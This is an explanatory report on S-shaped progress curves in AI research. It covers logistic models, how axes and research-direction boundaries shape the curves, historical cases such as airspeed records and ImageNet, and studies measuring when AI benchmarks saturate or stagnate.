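# S-shaped progress curves in research directions and AI benchmarks

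## What a progress curve is and why its slope matters

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) research often follows an S-shaped curve. Results on a test, or within a line of work, improve slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach a limit. Biologists use curves of this shape to describe growing populations, and psychologists use them to describe people learning a skill. The shape matters in AI because a laboratory with a fixed number of researchers and computers has to choose which lines of work to continue. The sensible choice depends on how much more each line will yield, which may have little to do with how well it has done so far.

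### Directions, benchmarks and limits

A research direction is a line of work that pursues one goal with one family of methods, such as using reinforcement learning to improve a language model's mathematics. In this kind of training, the model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. The frontier score on a benchmark is the highest score any system has reached by a given date. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, computes it as a running maximum over language models in order of release, so it never falls, even when a new model does worse than earlier ones.

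A progress curve plots the best result so far, in a direction or on a benchmark, against time, effort or computing power. Most of the work doesn't appear on the curve because it doesn't improve on the best result. *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 134 day-long tasks for AI agents, models that act on their own over many steps. On one task, an agent spent 12 hours trying to reconstruct the published analysis of a gravitational-wave signal. It made 224 submissions, and only 27 of them raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. The run's progress curve climbs from 42.8 to 67.0 in uneven jumps.

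The floor of a curve is the score a system gets without the ability being tested. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that random guessing earns 25% on a test with four options per question, and that errors in a benchmark can keep scores below 100%. The ceiling, the highest result attainable on a measure, may therefore be below the nominal maximum.

Research problems can have floors and ceilings too. Anthropic's June 2026 statement *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The floor was the weak supervisor's own performance, and the ceiling was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A group of Anthropic's Claude agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours. That left almost nothing to gain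 on this measure, but the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so the wider problem remained open.

The marginal return is the progress gained from one more unit of effort, which is the slope of the progress curve when plotted against effort. The inflection point is where growth stops speeding up and starts slowing down, so the slope is greatest there. A flat stretch can mean saturation, with the top systems bunched near the ceiling, or stagnation, with scores stuck well below it.

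### The logistic curve

The standard S-shaped function is the logistic curve. With a floor added, its formula is

$$S(t) = L + \frac{U - L}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$$

Here $S(t)$ is the score at time $t$, $L$ is the floor and $U$ is the ceiling. The midpoint $t_0$ is the time at which the score stands halfway between floor and ceiling, and on this curve it is also the inflection point. The growth rate $k$ sets how abruptly the rise happens, and $e$ is the constant 2.718. The slope has a simple form:

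$$\frac{dS}{dt} = k\,\frac{(S - L)(U - S)}{U - L}$$

It multiplies the progress already made, $S - L$, by the progress still possible, $U - S$. Growth is slow when either is small.

Zhu and colleagues propose a mechanism that would lead to such a product. They treat a task as a network of small parts that count toward the score, in which each solved part helps to unlock unsolved ones. For example, a program that runs makes debugging possible, and a proved lemma makes the next proof easier. Progress then depends on both how many solved parts can help and how many unsolved parts remain.

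A benchmark might have a floor of 20%, a ceiling of 95%, a midpoint in year 4 and a growth rate of 1 per year.

| Year | Score (%) | Gain over the next year (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.3 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 23.6 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 28.9 | 11.2 |
| 3 | 40.2 | 17.3 |
| 4 | 57.5 | 17.3 |
| 5 | 74.8 | 11.2 |
| 6 | 86.1 | 5.4 |
| 7 | 91.4 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 93.7 | 0.8 |

The score rises by about 17 points from year 3 to year 4. The smallest yearly gain, about 2 points, comes between years 7 and 8, when the score is highest.

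The latest year's gain is not a safe guide to the next year's either. The score rises by 5.4 points between years 1 and 2 and by the same amount between years 6 and 7, but the following year's gain is 11.2 points in the first case and 2.2 in the second.

The formula gives the answer once the ceiling, midpoint and growth rate are known, but people have to estimate these from the part of the curve that has already happened, and several shapes may fit that part. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), for example, an S-curve and a straight line both fit the same reinforcement-learning runs well.

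### Three horizontal axes

Researchers plot progress curves against calendar time, research effort (people, working hours or number of experiments) or computing power. The choice can completely change the curve's shape.

Suppose every 100 experiments in some research direction add one point. The topic comes into fashion and goes out again, so teams run 100 experiments in the first year, then 500, 1,000, 500 and 100. The yearly gains are 1, 5, 10, 5 and 1 points. The cumulative gain forms an S when plotted against calendar time, but a straight line when plotted against the number of experiments. The marginal return never changed, and the S flattened only because people left the topic.

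Computer chips are a real example of the opposite case. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) note in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that the number of transistors on a chip grew by around 35% a year for nearly half a century. That growth is a straight line against calendar time on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal percentage changes. But each doubling of density came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity, which they define as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, fell by about 6.8% a year for chips. Plotted against cumulative research effort instead of calendar time, the same progress therefore shows a severe slowdown.

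Sometimes the data cannot show which axis is right. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) compared two rules for the falling cost of 51 products and technologies. Cost falls by a constant factor each time cumulative production doubles under the first rule, and by a constant percentage each year under the second. If production grows by a constant percentage a year, the two rules give identical predictions, a point they credit to Sahal in 1979. AI has a similar problem, because spending on computing power has also grown exponentially. A steady rise over time could come from better methods or bigger budgets, and if budgets stopped growing, the curve could bend with no change in the methods.

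Even a change from hours to the logarithm of hours matters. Zhu and colleagues found that the average score over their 134 tasks follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of working time:

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

$S_{\max}$ is the ceiling, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time needed to reach half of it, and $\beta$ sets the steepness. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 after two hours and 51.3 after twelve, with gains of 6.7, 2.4, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.4 points over the successive two-hour intervals. On a linear time axis, these readings slow down from the start and show no slow opening phase. The average curve is smooth, but curves for single tasks have long plateaus and sudden jumps.

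The vertical scale can also bend or straighten a curve. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) consider an answer that is correct only if all of its many tokens are, where tokens are the word fragments a language model produces one at a time. They assume that the model's error on each token shrinks as a power law in computing power, so each tenfold increase removes the same fraction of it. Accuracy then traces a very gradual S against computing power and a sharper S against its logarithm. If the error rate is also plotted on a logarithmic scale, the curve becomes nearly straight once errors are rare. Each halving of the error takes roughly 90 times the computing power.

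Ho and colleagues used a related method to straighten real benchmark records. They took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, assumed that each score is an S-shaped function of the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty, and estimated both from the scores. The fit uses no dates, yet the estimated capability of the best models rises in a roughly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year, while individual benchmarks saturate one after another.

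A marginal return means little without its units. In the worked example, the step from year 7 to year 8 adds only 2.2 points but closes more than 60% of the remaining gap to the ceiling. If every error has serious consequences, that year may be the most valuable. Fogelson and colleagues make a similar point with two software engineers. One checks an AI agent's code at regular intervals and wants it to be right, so better models matter less and less as accuracy nears 100%. The other wants the agent to handle longer and longer tasks, and task length has no upper limit.

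### What a learned judge has to predict

A learned judge is a model trained on past outcomes to predict how much proposed research will yield. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built one from OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1. They collected 6,000 pairs of ideas from published papers. The ideas in each pair share a goal, and a label marks the one that won on more benchmarks. After training on these labels, the judge reads descriptions of two new ideas and summaries of related papers, then predicts which idea will do better. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies the same method to 11,488 pairs from 724 benchmark leaderboards.

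"Yield" can mean citations as well as experimental results. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trains a judge model on citations, so the model learns which papers other scientists will cite. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), models with no special training as judges forecast whether each of their own proposed experiments would pass a threshold, then ranked the proposals.

None of these outputs is a marginal return. A verdict that idea A beats idea B compares the results of two finished pieces of work, but doesn't estimate how much another month on either would add. To advise on whether to continue a direction, a judge needs to be trained with a different label, the gain that followed from the next unit of effort, given the record up to that point.

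Suppose two directions follow the curve in the table above, one now in year 7 and the other in year 1, with equal effort each year and points of equal value. The older direction has the higher score (91% against 24%) and the higher average gain so far (10 points a year against 2). But over the next two years it will gain about 3 points, while the younger one will gain about 17. A judge that chose by current score or past average would therefore pick the direction that will gain less.

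In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) compared recipes for reinforcement learning in training runs that used more than 400,000 hours of processor time. For each recipe, they fitted an S-curve of performance against computing power, with its own ceiling, midpoint and steepness. Some recipes that led when computing power was limited fell behind when there was more of it. Some changes to a recipe mainly altered how quickly it approached its ceiling, while others moved the ceiling. For example, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61% of problems solved. Comparing scores at a single, small amount of computing power would not have separated the two kinds of change.

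The question has become more pressing as AI systems take over running experiments. Anthropic wrote in its June statement that writing code and running experiments now take almost no human time, though they still use computing power, and that the question becomes which experiments are worth running. It named research taste and judgment, including judging "when an approach is a dead end", as an area where people still had the advantage "for now". In this report's terms, a dead end is a direction whose marginal return has dropped to almost nothing and will not recover. An agent that cannot recognise a dead end can keep using computing power on it indefinitely, and its best-so-far score will not show the problem because that score never falls.

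Part of that human advantage has since shrunk. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts the same research problems and 40 hours on a single processor. The contestants only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent did all the coding. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Contestants could drop an unpromising experiment or switch methods, but they never had to decide whether the problem itself was still worth pursuing, because Jaffe and Sherburn had chosen the problems in advance.

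## Where one research direction ends and the next begins

Outside a test like Jaffe and Sherburn's, someone has to decide what counts as the same line of work, and that decision can change the shape of the progress curve. A laboratory that treats each new network design as a separate direction will see many short curves that soon flatten, but it may see a single curve that has been rising for decades if it treats them all as one direction. Business scholars encountered this problem long before AI researchers did.

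### The technology S-curve

Richard Foster, a consultant at McKinsey, popularised the S-curve among managers in *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986). Foster plotted a technology's performance against the effort firms had put into it. Early effort goes into learning and failed experiments, so performance improves little. Once firms know what they are doing, each unit of effort improves performance much more, until the technology nears a limit set by physics or by its basic design. One of Foster's cases was the cord that reinforces tyres, where nylon replaced rayon and polyester later challenged nylon. Foster advised firms near the top of one curve to move to the next technology before a newcomer does.

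To follow that advice, a firm has to know that the technology has reached its limit, not just that the firm has run out of ideas for improving it. Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School examined this problem in two 1992 papers on the disk-drive industry. The first found that components, such as the heads that read and write data, followed S-curves, but that the curves flattened at different levels in different firms. IBM switched early from ferrite heads to newer thin-film ones, while Fujitsu and Hitachi kept improving ferrite heads well past the level IBM had reached with them. Firms that switched aggressively gained no strategic advantage. Christensen also suggested that forecasting a slowdown can cause it, because managers who decide that a technology is mature move their engineers elsewhere, and the technology stops improving.

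The second paper, Christensen (1992), *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve. Part II*, examined changes in architecture, meaning the way components fit together. In these cases, newcomers did have an advantage over established firms. The usual drawing shows a new S-curve starting below an old one and then crossing it, which doesn't fit these cases well. A small drive that held less data could still win customers who cared about size, so the old and new designs competed on different measures and their curves don't share a vertical axis.

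In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested whether technologies follow an S-curve by tracking 14 of them in four markets, including computer monitors and desktop printers. They objected that the case for the S-curve rested partly on circular definitions, so they separated technologies by their underlying scientific principle. Inkjet and laser printing, for example, count as two technologies regardless of how well either performs. Using this definition, they found no general pattern of a single S. Performance stayed flat for long periods and then jumped, at irregular intervals, and the largest jumps tended to follow long flat periods. The performance curves of rival technologies crossed more than once in some cases and never in others.

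Sood and Tellis studied only fourteen technologies, and they plotted performance against calendar time, whereas Foster plotted it against effort. Some of their plateaus may therefore be years in which few people were working on the technology. Still, many of the plateaus came before a jump, so a plateau doesn't reliably mean that progress has ended. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) built this pattern into a forecasting model called Step And Wait. They compared it with several alternatives, including Moore's law, in which performance grows exponentially, and the S-shaped Gompertz curve.

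### The airspeed record

The speed record for aircraft is a popular example of stacked S-curves. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an Astral Codex Ten essay about AI forecasting (a sigmoid is an S-shaped curve), interprets the record as three or four generations of technology. Each improved until it reached its limits, and then a better one replaced it. Some models of AI progress have the same structure, with many S-curves multiplied together.

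The official record began at 41 km/h in 1906. It now stands at 3,530 km/h, which an American SR-71 Blackbird reconnaissance aircraft reached in July 1976. Splitting the history by engine type gives these average gains:

| Engine | Period | Record speed (km/h) | Average gain per year (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piston | 1920–1939 | 275 to 755 | 25 |
| Piston | 1939–2017 | 755 to 855 | 1.3 |
| Jet | 1945–1953 | 976 to 1,215 | 30 |
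| Jet | 1953–1965 | 1,215 to 3,332 | 184 |
| Jet | 1965–1976 | 3,332 to 3,530 | 18 |
| Jet | 1976–2026 | 3,530 | 0 |

Speed records for piston-engined aircraft levelled off, partly because of physics. Near the speed of sound, shock waves form around an aircraft and its propeller, which makes it very hard to fly faster. But effort also collapsed after 1945, when air forces put their money into jets, and the later piston records came from enthusiasts flying modified wartime fighters. Nobody knows how fast a piston aircraft would be after another 80 years of serious work. The record also depends on how the direction is defined. If the direction is "propellers" instead of "piston engines", it includes the Tupolev Tu-114, an airliner with turbine-driven propellers that reached 877 km/h in 1960, which is faster than the piston record of 2017.

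The jet rows do not form a single S. The record rose slowly for eight years, and an observer in late 1953 could reasonably have concluded that jets were close to their top speed. It then almost tripled in under twelve years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* treats the whole history as two straight lines that meet in March 1956, when a British research jet, the Fairey Delta 2, raised the record by 310 mph (about 500 km/h), equal to 19 years of progress at the earlier rate of 16 mph a year. AI Impacts puts growth from then until 1965 at 129 mph a year. That figure seems to include the 1956 jump, since growth from the Delta's speed works out at about 103 mph a year. Either rate is far above the earlier 16 mph a year.

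The official speed record fits awkwardly with the story of engine generations. The switch from propellers to jets hardly shows in it, because the gain between 1939 and 1945 was close to the old trend. The big break came in 1956, when the jet engine was already standard. A boundary drawn where the curve bends would therefore fall in the middle of the jet age, while one drawn at the change of engine would leave a stall and a jump within a single direction.

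The plateau since 1976 is different. According to Astral Codex Ten, the last technology was the ramjet, an engine with no compressor that uses the aircraft's speed to compress the incoming air. In this account, ramjets reached their limit at about 3,500 km/h, and nobody had enough economic or regulatory reason to develop anything better. I would not put much weight on the engine limit as an explanation.

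The SR-71 flew on turbojets that worked partly like ramjets at high speed. An uncrewed ramjet test vehicle, the Lockheed X-7, had already passed 4,600 km/h in the 1950s. Altman, Newdick and Rogoway (2026) write in *Could NASA's SR-71 Blackbird Be Modified To Reach Mach 4?* that the SR-71's airframe could fly faster than its known top speed, and that new engines might make this possible.

Lack of demand is the better explanation. Invention & Technology's *The Closing of the Aviation Frontier* puts the limit of practical flight below Mach 3.2 (3.2 times the speed of sound) and describes the SR-71 as a special-purpose machine that the rest of aviation was never going to follow. So the record looks like stagnation rather than saturation, and it could start moving again. In September, D'Urso and Cenciotti (2026) reported in *Is An SR-71 Blackbird Returning to Flight 27 Years Later?* that NASA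 had taken one of the aircraft off display, although that is far from a record attempt.

Even the plateau depends on the official record's rules, which cover only crewed aircraft that take off under their own power. The X-15, a crewed rocket plane that a bomber carried aloft and released, reached 7,274 km/h in 1967, and NASA's uncrewed X-43A reached 10,870 km/h in 2004. If we defined the direction as "fast flight in the atmosphere", progress would not have ended in 1976.

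### Three boundaries in image recognition

AI research has the same difficulty. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is the best-known test of image classification, the task of naming what a picture shows. Someone studying progress on ImageNet could define the research direction as image classification, convolutional networks or residual connections.

The label "image classification" gives the longest rise. The best accuracy on ImageNet went from about 63% in 2012 to about 91% in 2022, and more than one family of methods contributed. Like the airspeed record, this curve can keep rising while gains from each family of methods level off, at least until accuracy nears the highest score the test allows.

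The progress curve for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image, is more ambiguous because its shape depends on where it starts. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained one of these networks to read handwritten digits. A curve that starts then has the slow opening of an S, with two decades of modest progress before a steep rise in 2012, but a curve that starts in 2012 is steep from its first point.

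The end of the curve is just as unclear. Around 2020, transformers, the network design behind modern language models, began to overtake convolutional networks on ImageNet. Then Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, rebuilt a convolutional network with design choices and training methods borrowed from transformers. It reached 87.8% accuracy on ImageNet and competed well with transformers of similar size. If this network counts as convolutional, the old direction was still improving in 2022, but if it counts as a hybrid, it belongs to a new direction and the old one had already ended.

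Residual connections give the shortest curve. They add a layer's input to its output, which makes very deep networks trainable. Kaiming He and colleagues introduced them in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), where the gains from adding layers were already shrinking. Going from 50 layers to 101 cut the ImageNet error from 22.9% to 21.8%, but going from 101 to 152 cut it only to 21.4%. On a smaller dataset, a network with 1,202 layers did worse than one with 110.

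Yet adding layers was only one way to improve these networks. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) kept the 50-layer design but changed how they trained it, which raised its accuracy to 80.4%, from about 76% with older training methods. That gain counts as progress in "residual connections" only if the direction includes training methods. Residual connections are also a standard part of transformers, so they contribute to progress in language models, which image tests don't measure.

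"Image classification" is a goal without a method, and "residual connections" is a component that serves many goals. "Convolutional networks for image classification" has both a goal and a family of methods, so it is the only one of the three with a single well-defined progress curve, though someone still has to choose a starting date and a rule for hybrid methods. How broadly to define a direction also depends on the decision it informs. An engineer deciding whether to add 50 layers needs the curve for network depth, but that curve would not help a laboratory decide whether to keep its vision team.

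### Does every direction flatten?

People often say that all growth curves flatten in the end. For research directions, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A direction has a fixed goal, a fixed family of methods and a fixed measure of progress.
2. On that measure, those methods have a ceiling.
3. The best result so far never falls.
4. Therefore, gains above any given size must eventually run out.

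The conclusion does follow. Let $S_0$ be the current best result, $U$ the ceiling and $g_n \geq 0$ the gain from the $n$th further unit of effort. The gains cannot add up to more than the remaining distance:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} g_n \leq U - S_0$$

So at most $(U - S_0)/\varepsilon$ more units of effort can each bring a gain of $\varepsilon$ or more. For example, if the best score is $S_0 = 40$ and the ceiling is $U = 95$, at most eleven more units can each bring five points or more.

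This result is weak because it doesn't constrain how the gains are spaced. The eleven gains could come one after another, or a thousand fruitless units of effort could separate each from the next. The premises don't require a slow start, a single inflection point or a smooth decline, so the irregular steps that Sood and Tellis found are as consistent with the argument as a logistic curve is. A smooth decline would need a further premise, such as that researchers always take the largest gains first, and the large jumps after long standstills count against that premise.

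Most of the disagreement should be about premise 2. It is trivially true for accuracy, which cannot exceed 100%. Speed has no such maximum, so any ceiling has to come from the methods themselves, as when propellers lost efficiency because their blade tips neared the speed of sound. Nobody can currently say where the ceiling is for a family as broad as "neural networks trained with more computing power", or whether it is low enough to matter.

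Returns can also fall when performance has no ceiling. If performance grows with the logarithm of effort, it will eventually pass any given level, but each doubling of effort adds the same amount, so the marginal return shrinks towards zero. A direction's progress curve avoids flattening only if its measure is unbounded and its marginal returns don't shrink towards zero.

A more basic objection is that the claim may be true by definition. One common account of a technology's life cycle starts with the breakthrough that opens a new area and ends at the next major barrier. If a research direction ends when its methods stop producing progress, every completed direction must have flattened. A revival like that of convolutional networks can never count as a counterexample, because anyone defending the claim can call it a new direction.

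The natural reply is to define where a research direction ends before looking at its results. Astral Codex Ten draws a comparison with epidemics, in which infections slow as the disease runs out of people to infect. Epidemiologists can estimate the size of the susceptible population before that slowdown begins. Engine types can also be defined without reference to speed. Crewed aircraft with piston engines could have kept getting faster by 25 km/h a year, but they did not sustain that rate.

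This reply seems right, but it supports only the weaker claim that directions flatten eventually. Sood and Tellis set boundaries by scientific principle and found steps, and when the boundary was set by engine type, progress in jets stalled and then sped up. The weaker claim is hard to test because a direction that is still rising can always flatten later. Astral Codex Ten similarly complains that the slogan that all exponentials become sigmoids is "technically true" but gives no reason to expect the bend now.

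A testable claim that progress in a research direction is slowing needs a quantity and a deadline as well as a boundary. For example, one could predict that the next 500 experiments with convolutional networks on a given test will raise the best score by less than half as much as the last 500 did.

The training examples for a learned judge would need to define each research direction using only what was known at the time, and to keep the later record even where it includes a long standstill followed by a jump. If the people assembling the data instead looked back over old projects and cut each one off where progress stopped, every example would end in a plateau. The judge would then learn that progress in a direction always stops, when that pattern came only from how the examples were cut.

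## The shapes that published benchmark records take

A benchmark has clearer boundaries than a research direction because its tasks and scoring rule stay the same while methods change. Researchers can therefore plot its frontier score over time without first deciding which methods belong together. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest survey of such records.

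### Three shapes in 1,079 curves

Ott and colleagues took results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing from Papers With Code, a website that collected published scores. Many of these records were too short to have a shape, since only about half of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates. They therefore kept only records with at least five successive best results over at least a year. That left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks, some of which use more than one metric.

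To compare the curves, they carried each best result forward until a better one replaced it. They rescaled every curve to run from 0 at its first result to 1 at its last, and stretched or squeezed it to a common length. A self-organising map, a type of neural network that places similar items close together, sorted the curves into three groups.

| Shape | Curves | Share | Example of the pattern |
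|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous growth | 460 | 43% | ImageNet |
| Early rise, then flattening | 378 | 35% | UCF101 (recognising actions in videos) |
| Flat stretch, then a jump | 241 | 22% | PROTEINS (telling enzymes from other proteins) |

None of these shapes is an S, but that doesn't mean S-curves are rare, because a short record may cover only part of one. Depending on which years someone observes, the logistic curve from the earlier worked example produces all three shapes:

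| Years observed | Scores (%) | Rescaled from 0 to 1 | Apparent shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 21.3, 23.6, 28.9, 40.2 | 0, 0.12, 0.40, 1 | Slow start, then a jump |
| 3 to 5 | 40.2, 57.5, 74.8 | 0, 0.50, 1 | Continuous growth |
| 5 to 8 | 74.8, 86.1, 91.4, 93.7 | 0, 0.60, 0.88, 1 | Early flattening |

So the counts are compatible with a world in which every benchmark follows an S, and also with one in which none does.

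The rescaling causes a more serious problem. Ott and colleagues measure each gain as a share of the distance between the first result and the last one on record:

$$r_i = \frac{R_i - R_{i-1}}{M - A}$$

Here $R_i$ is the $i$th best result, $A$ is the first result and $M$ is the last. These shares add up to 1 for every benchmark, even if no result came near its ceiling. Suppose scores on one benchmark go 40, 50, 56, 58 before researchers lose interest in it, while scores on another go 60, 80, 92, 96 and stop because almost nothing is left to solve. After rescaling, both sequences become 0, 0.56, 0.89, 1, so the abandoned benchmark looks as complete as the nearly solved one.

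Ott and colleagues recognise that a record can go flat because the technology has stopped improving, because researchers have stopped trying or because the benchmark has reached its ceiling. They chose data-driven scaling because nobody had worked out realistic floors and ceilings for thousands of tests. With this scaling, the 378 early-flattening curves are not a count of saturated benchmarks. Some probably flattened because researchers lost interest, since attention was very uneven. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as the other 78% combined.

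Missing data can also change a curve's shape. To find out how much Papers With Code had missed, researchers sampled 365 papers that cited any of 20 datasets and found 14 with record results. Scaling up from that sample, they estimated that the website held about a third of all record results. Because the estimate rests on only 14 papers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to a half. If the missing results are intermediate steps, a steady climb will look like a flat stretch followed by a jump.

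The survey concludes that progress on particular tasks usually followed no clear pattern, with unexpected bursts and long halts. This agrees with what Sood and Tellis found for older technologies. The survey's scores end in mid-2021, so it does not cover the current generation of language models.

More recent records depend on attention in the same way. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compares progress across several groups of benchmarks and finds the steepest curves where leaderboards are busiest. It also finds that progress in coding is strongest on well-specified tasks that software can check automatically. It describes a feedback loop in which frequent measurement encourages optimisation, which raises scores and attracts more attention. Tests of long documents and of AI agents have fewer data points and often show slower progress. Some of that difference may arise because the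 tasks are harder, and some because researchers may work on them less and report results less often.

### Measuring whether a benchmark is used up

Another approach is to ignore a benchmark's history and check whether its scores still separate today's best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) does this for 60 text-only benchmarks. It starts with 190 benchmarks from major AI developers' reports, keeps those that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards, and adds others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps.

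Their saturation index compares the best model's score, $s_1$, with the fifth-best model's score, $s_5$. Any score on a finite test is partly luck, so the index measures the gap between the two in units of the expected noise:

$$\text{SE}_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1) + s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}_\Delta}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

$\text{SE}_\Delta$ is the standard error of the gap, which is the typical size of a difference due to chance, and $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of questions. When the top five models have similar scores, $R$ is close to 0 and the index $S$ is close to 1, and $S$ falls toward 0 as their scores spread out. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "high" from 0.7 and "very high" from 0.9.

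By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, and 14 of those were in the very high group.

The result depends heavily on $n_{\text{eff}}$. In ordinary statistics this would be the number of questions, $n$, but Akhtar and colleagues use its square root. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and they wanted to keep the largest ones from getting very low scores because of their size alone.

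Suppose the best model scores 90% on a test of 1,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 88%. The square root of 1,000 is about 31.6, so:

$$\text{SE}_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{0.09 + 0.1056}{31.6}} \approx 0.079, \qquad R = \frac{0.02}{0.079} \approx 0.25, \qquad S \approx 0.94$$

Counting all 1,000 questions lowers the standard error to 0.014, raises $R$ to 1.43 and lowers the index to 0.13. This changes the leaderboard's saturation from "very high" to "low".

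Rerunning the analysis with the full number of questions left only 18% of the benchmarks in the same category. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two versions. The "nearly half" figure therefore results partly from the square root, and the study is better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than others than about how many are saturated.

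The study also tested popular ideas about what makes a benchmark last. Age had only a weak effect in the direct comparison. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were highly saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. However, age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation in a regression that considered many properties together. The sample may hide part of the effect, because developers tend to stop reporting a benchmark once every model does well on it, so old, saturated benchmarks were less likely to be included.

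The other consistent predictor was test size, with larger tests less saturated. This is at least partly due to the formula, since a larger $n$ reduces the standard error and so lowers the index even when the models' scores don't change.

Private test questions are harder for models to memorise during training, but keeping them private made no detectable difference to whether a benchmark was saturated. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the saturation rate among private benchmarks in general would run from 7% to 93%. The data could have revealed only an enormous benefit, so they give little reason to stop keeping questions secret.

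The comparison of 28 multiple-choice and 31 open-ended benchmarks is better balanced, and it also showed no meaningful difference. Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

### Flat at 79% and flat at 99%

Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation, in which the top models' scores cluster near the ceiling, from stagnation, in which they cluster well below it and a better method could start the curve rising again.

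The index cannot distinguish the two because it has no independent estimate of the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues instead use the highest score so far, which the best model matches by definition. Every leaderboard with bunched scores therefore counts as near its ceiling.

The saturation index that Akhtar and colleagues use can be high even when the best models are well short of a perfect score. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2%, and the index is 0.92. On LiveBench, a mixed test with regularly updated questions, the best scores are only around 79%, but the index is 0.99. Akhtar and colleagues themselves describe LiveBench as a case of stagnation.

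| Benchmark | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Index as published | Index with all questions counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

The last column follows from their formula and published figures. Counting every question does not solve the problem, because it lowers MATH-500's value to 0.14, which would mean "low" saturation for a test on which all five models answer at least 98% of questions correctly.

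If two leaderboards have equal gaps between scores, the formula gives a higher saturation index to the one with more left to solve. This is because chance variation is largest for scores near 50% and smallest for scores near 100%, so a gap of a given size is harder to detect in the middle of the range. On a 1,000-question test, the published-style index is 0.99 for scores of 51% and 50%, but 0.90 for scores of 99% and 98%.

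A simpler rule would use the score itself. Krakauer counts a benchmark as saturated when frontier models pass 90%, and separately measures the spread in scores among models from the same period. The 90% rule would correctly separate MATH-500 from LiveBench, but it would fail on a test whose answer key has so many errors that no model could reach 90%.

The difference matters because stagnation can end suddenly. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in slides that share the study's title, give the example of the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. General-purpose language models went from 0% to only about 5% on it between 2020 and mid-2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, reached 76%, so the flat stretch had not been the top of an S-curve.

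One practical test is to give models more computing power per question. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) did this and counted a curve as flat if ten times the computing power would add less than one percentage point. Most of the models it tested were still improving at the largest budget on cybersecurity tasks and on TerminalBench, which tests work in a computer's command line. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the two oldest models levelled off earlier, while later models generally kept improving. Scores on a leaderboard that gives every model a small budget could therefore level off while the models are capable of more. A score that stays flat with a much larger budget is stronger evidence of a limit, although the limit may lie in the model rather than the test.

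### Two steep rises

Humanity's Last Exam and the Remote Labor Index show how uneven the steep part of a benchmark record can be.

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 difficult questions from many academic subjects. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in early 2025, the best model scored 8%. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8%, or 64.7% with tools such as web search, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a reproduction of its test results. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 74.2% with tools by November.

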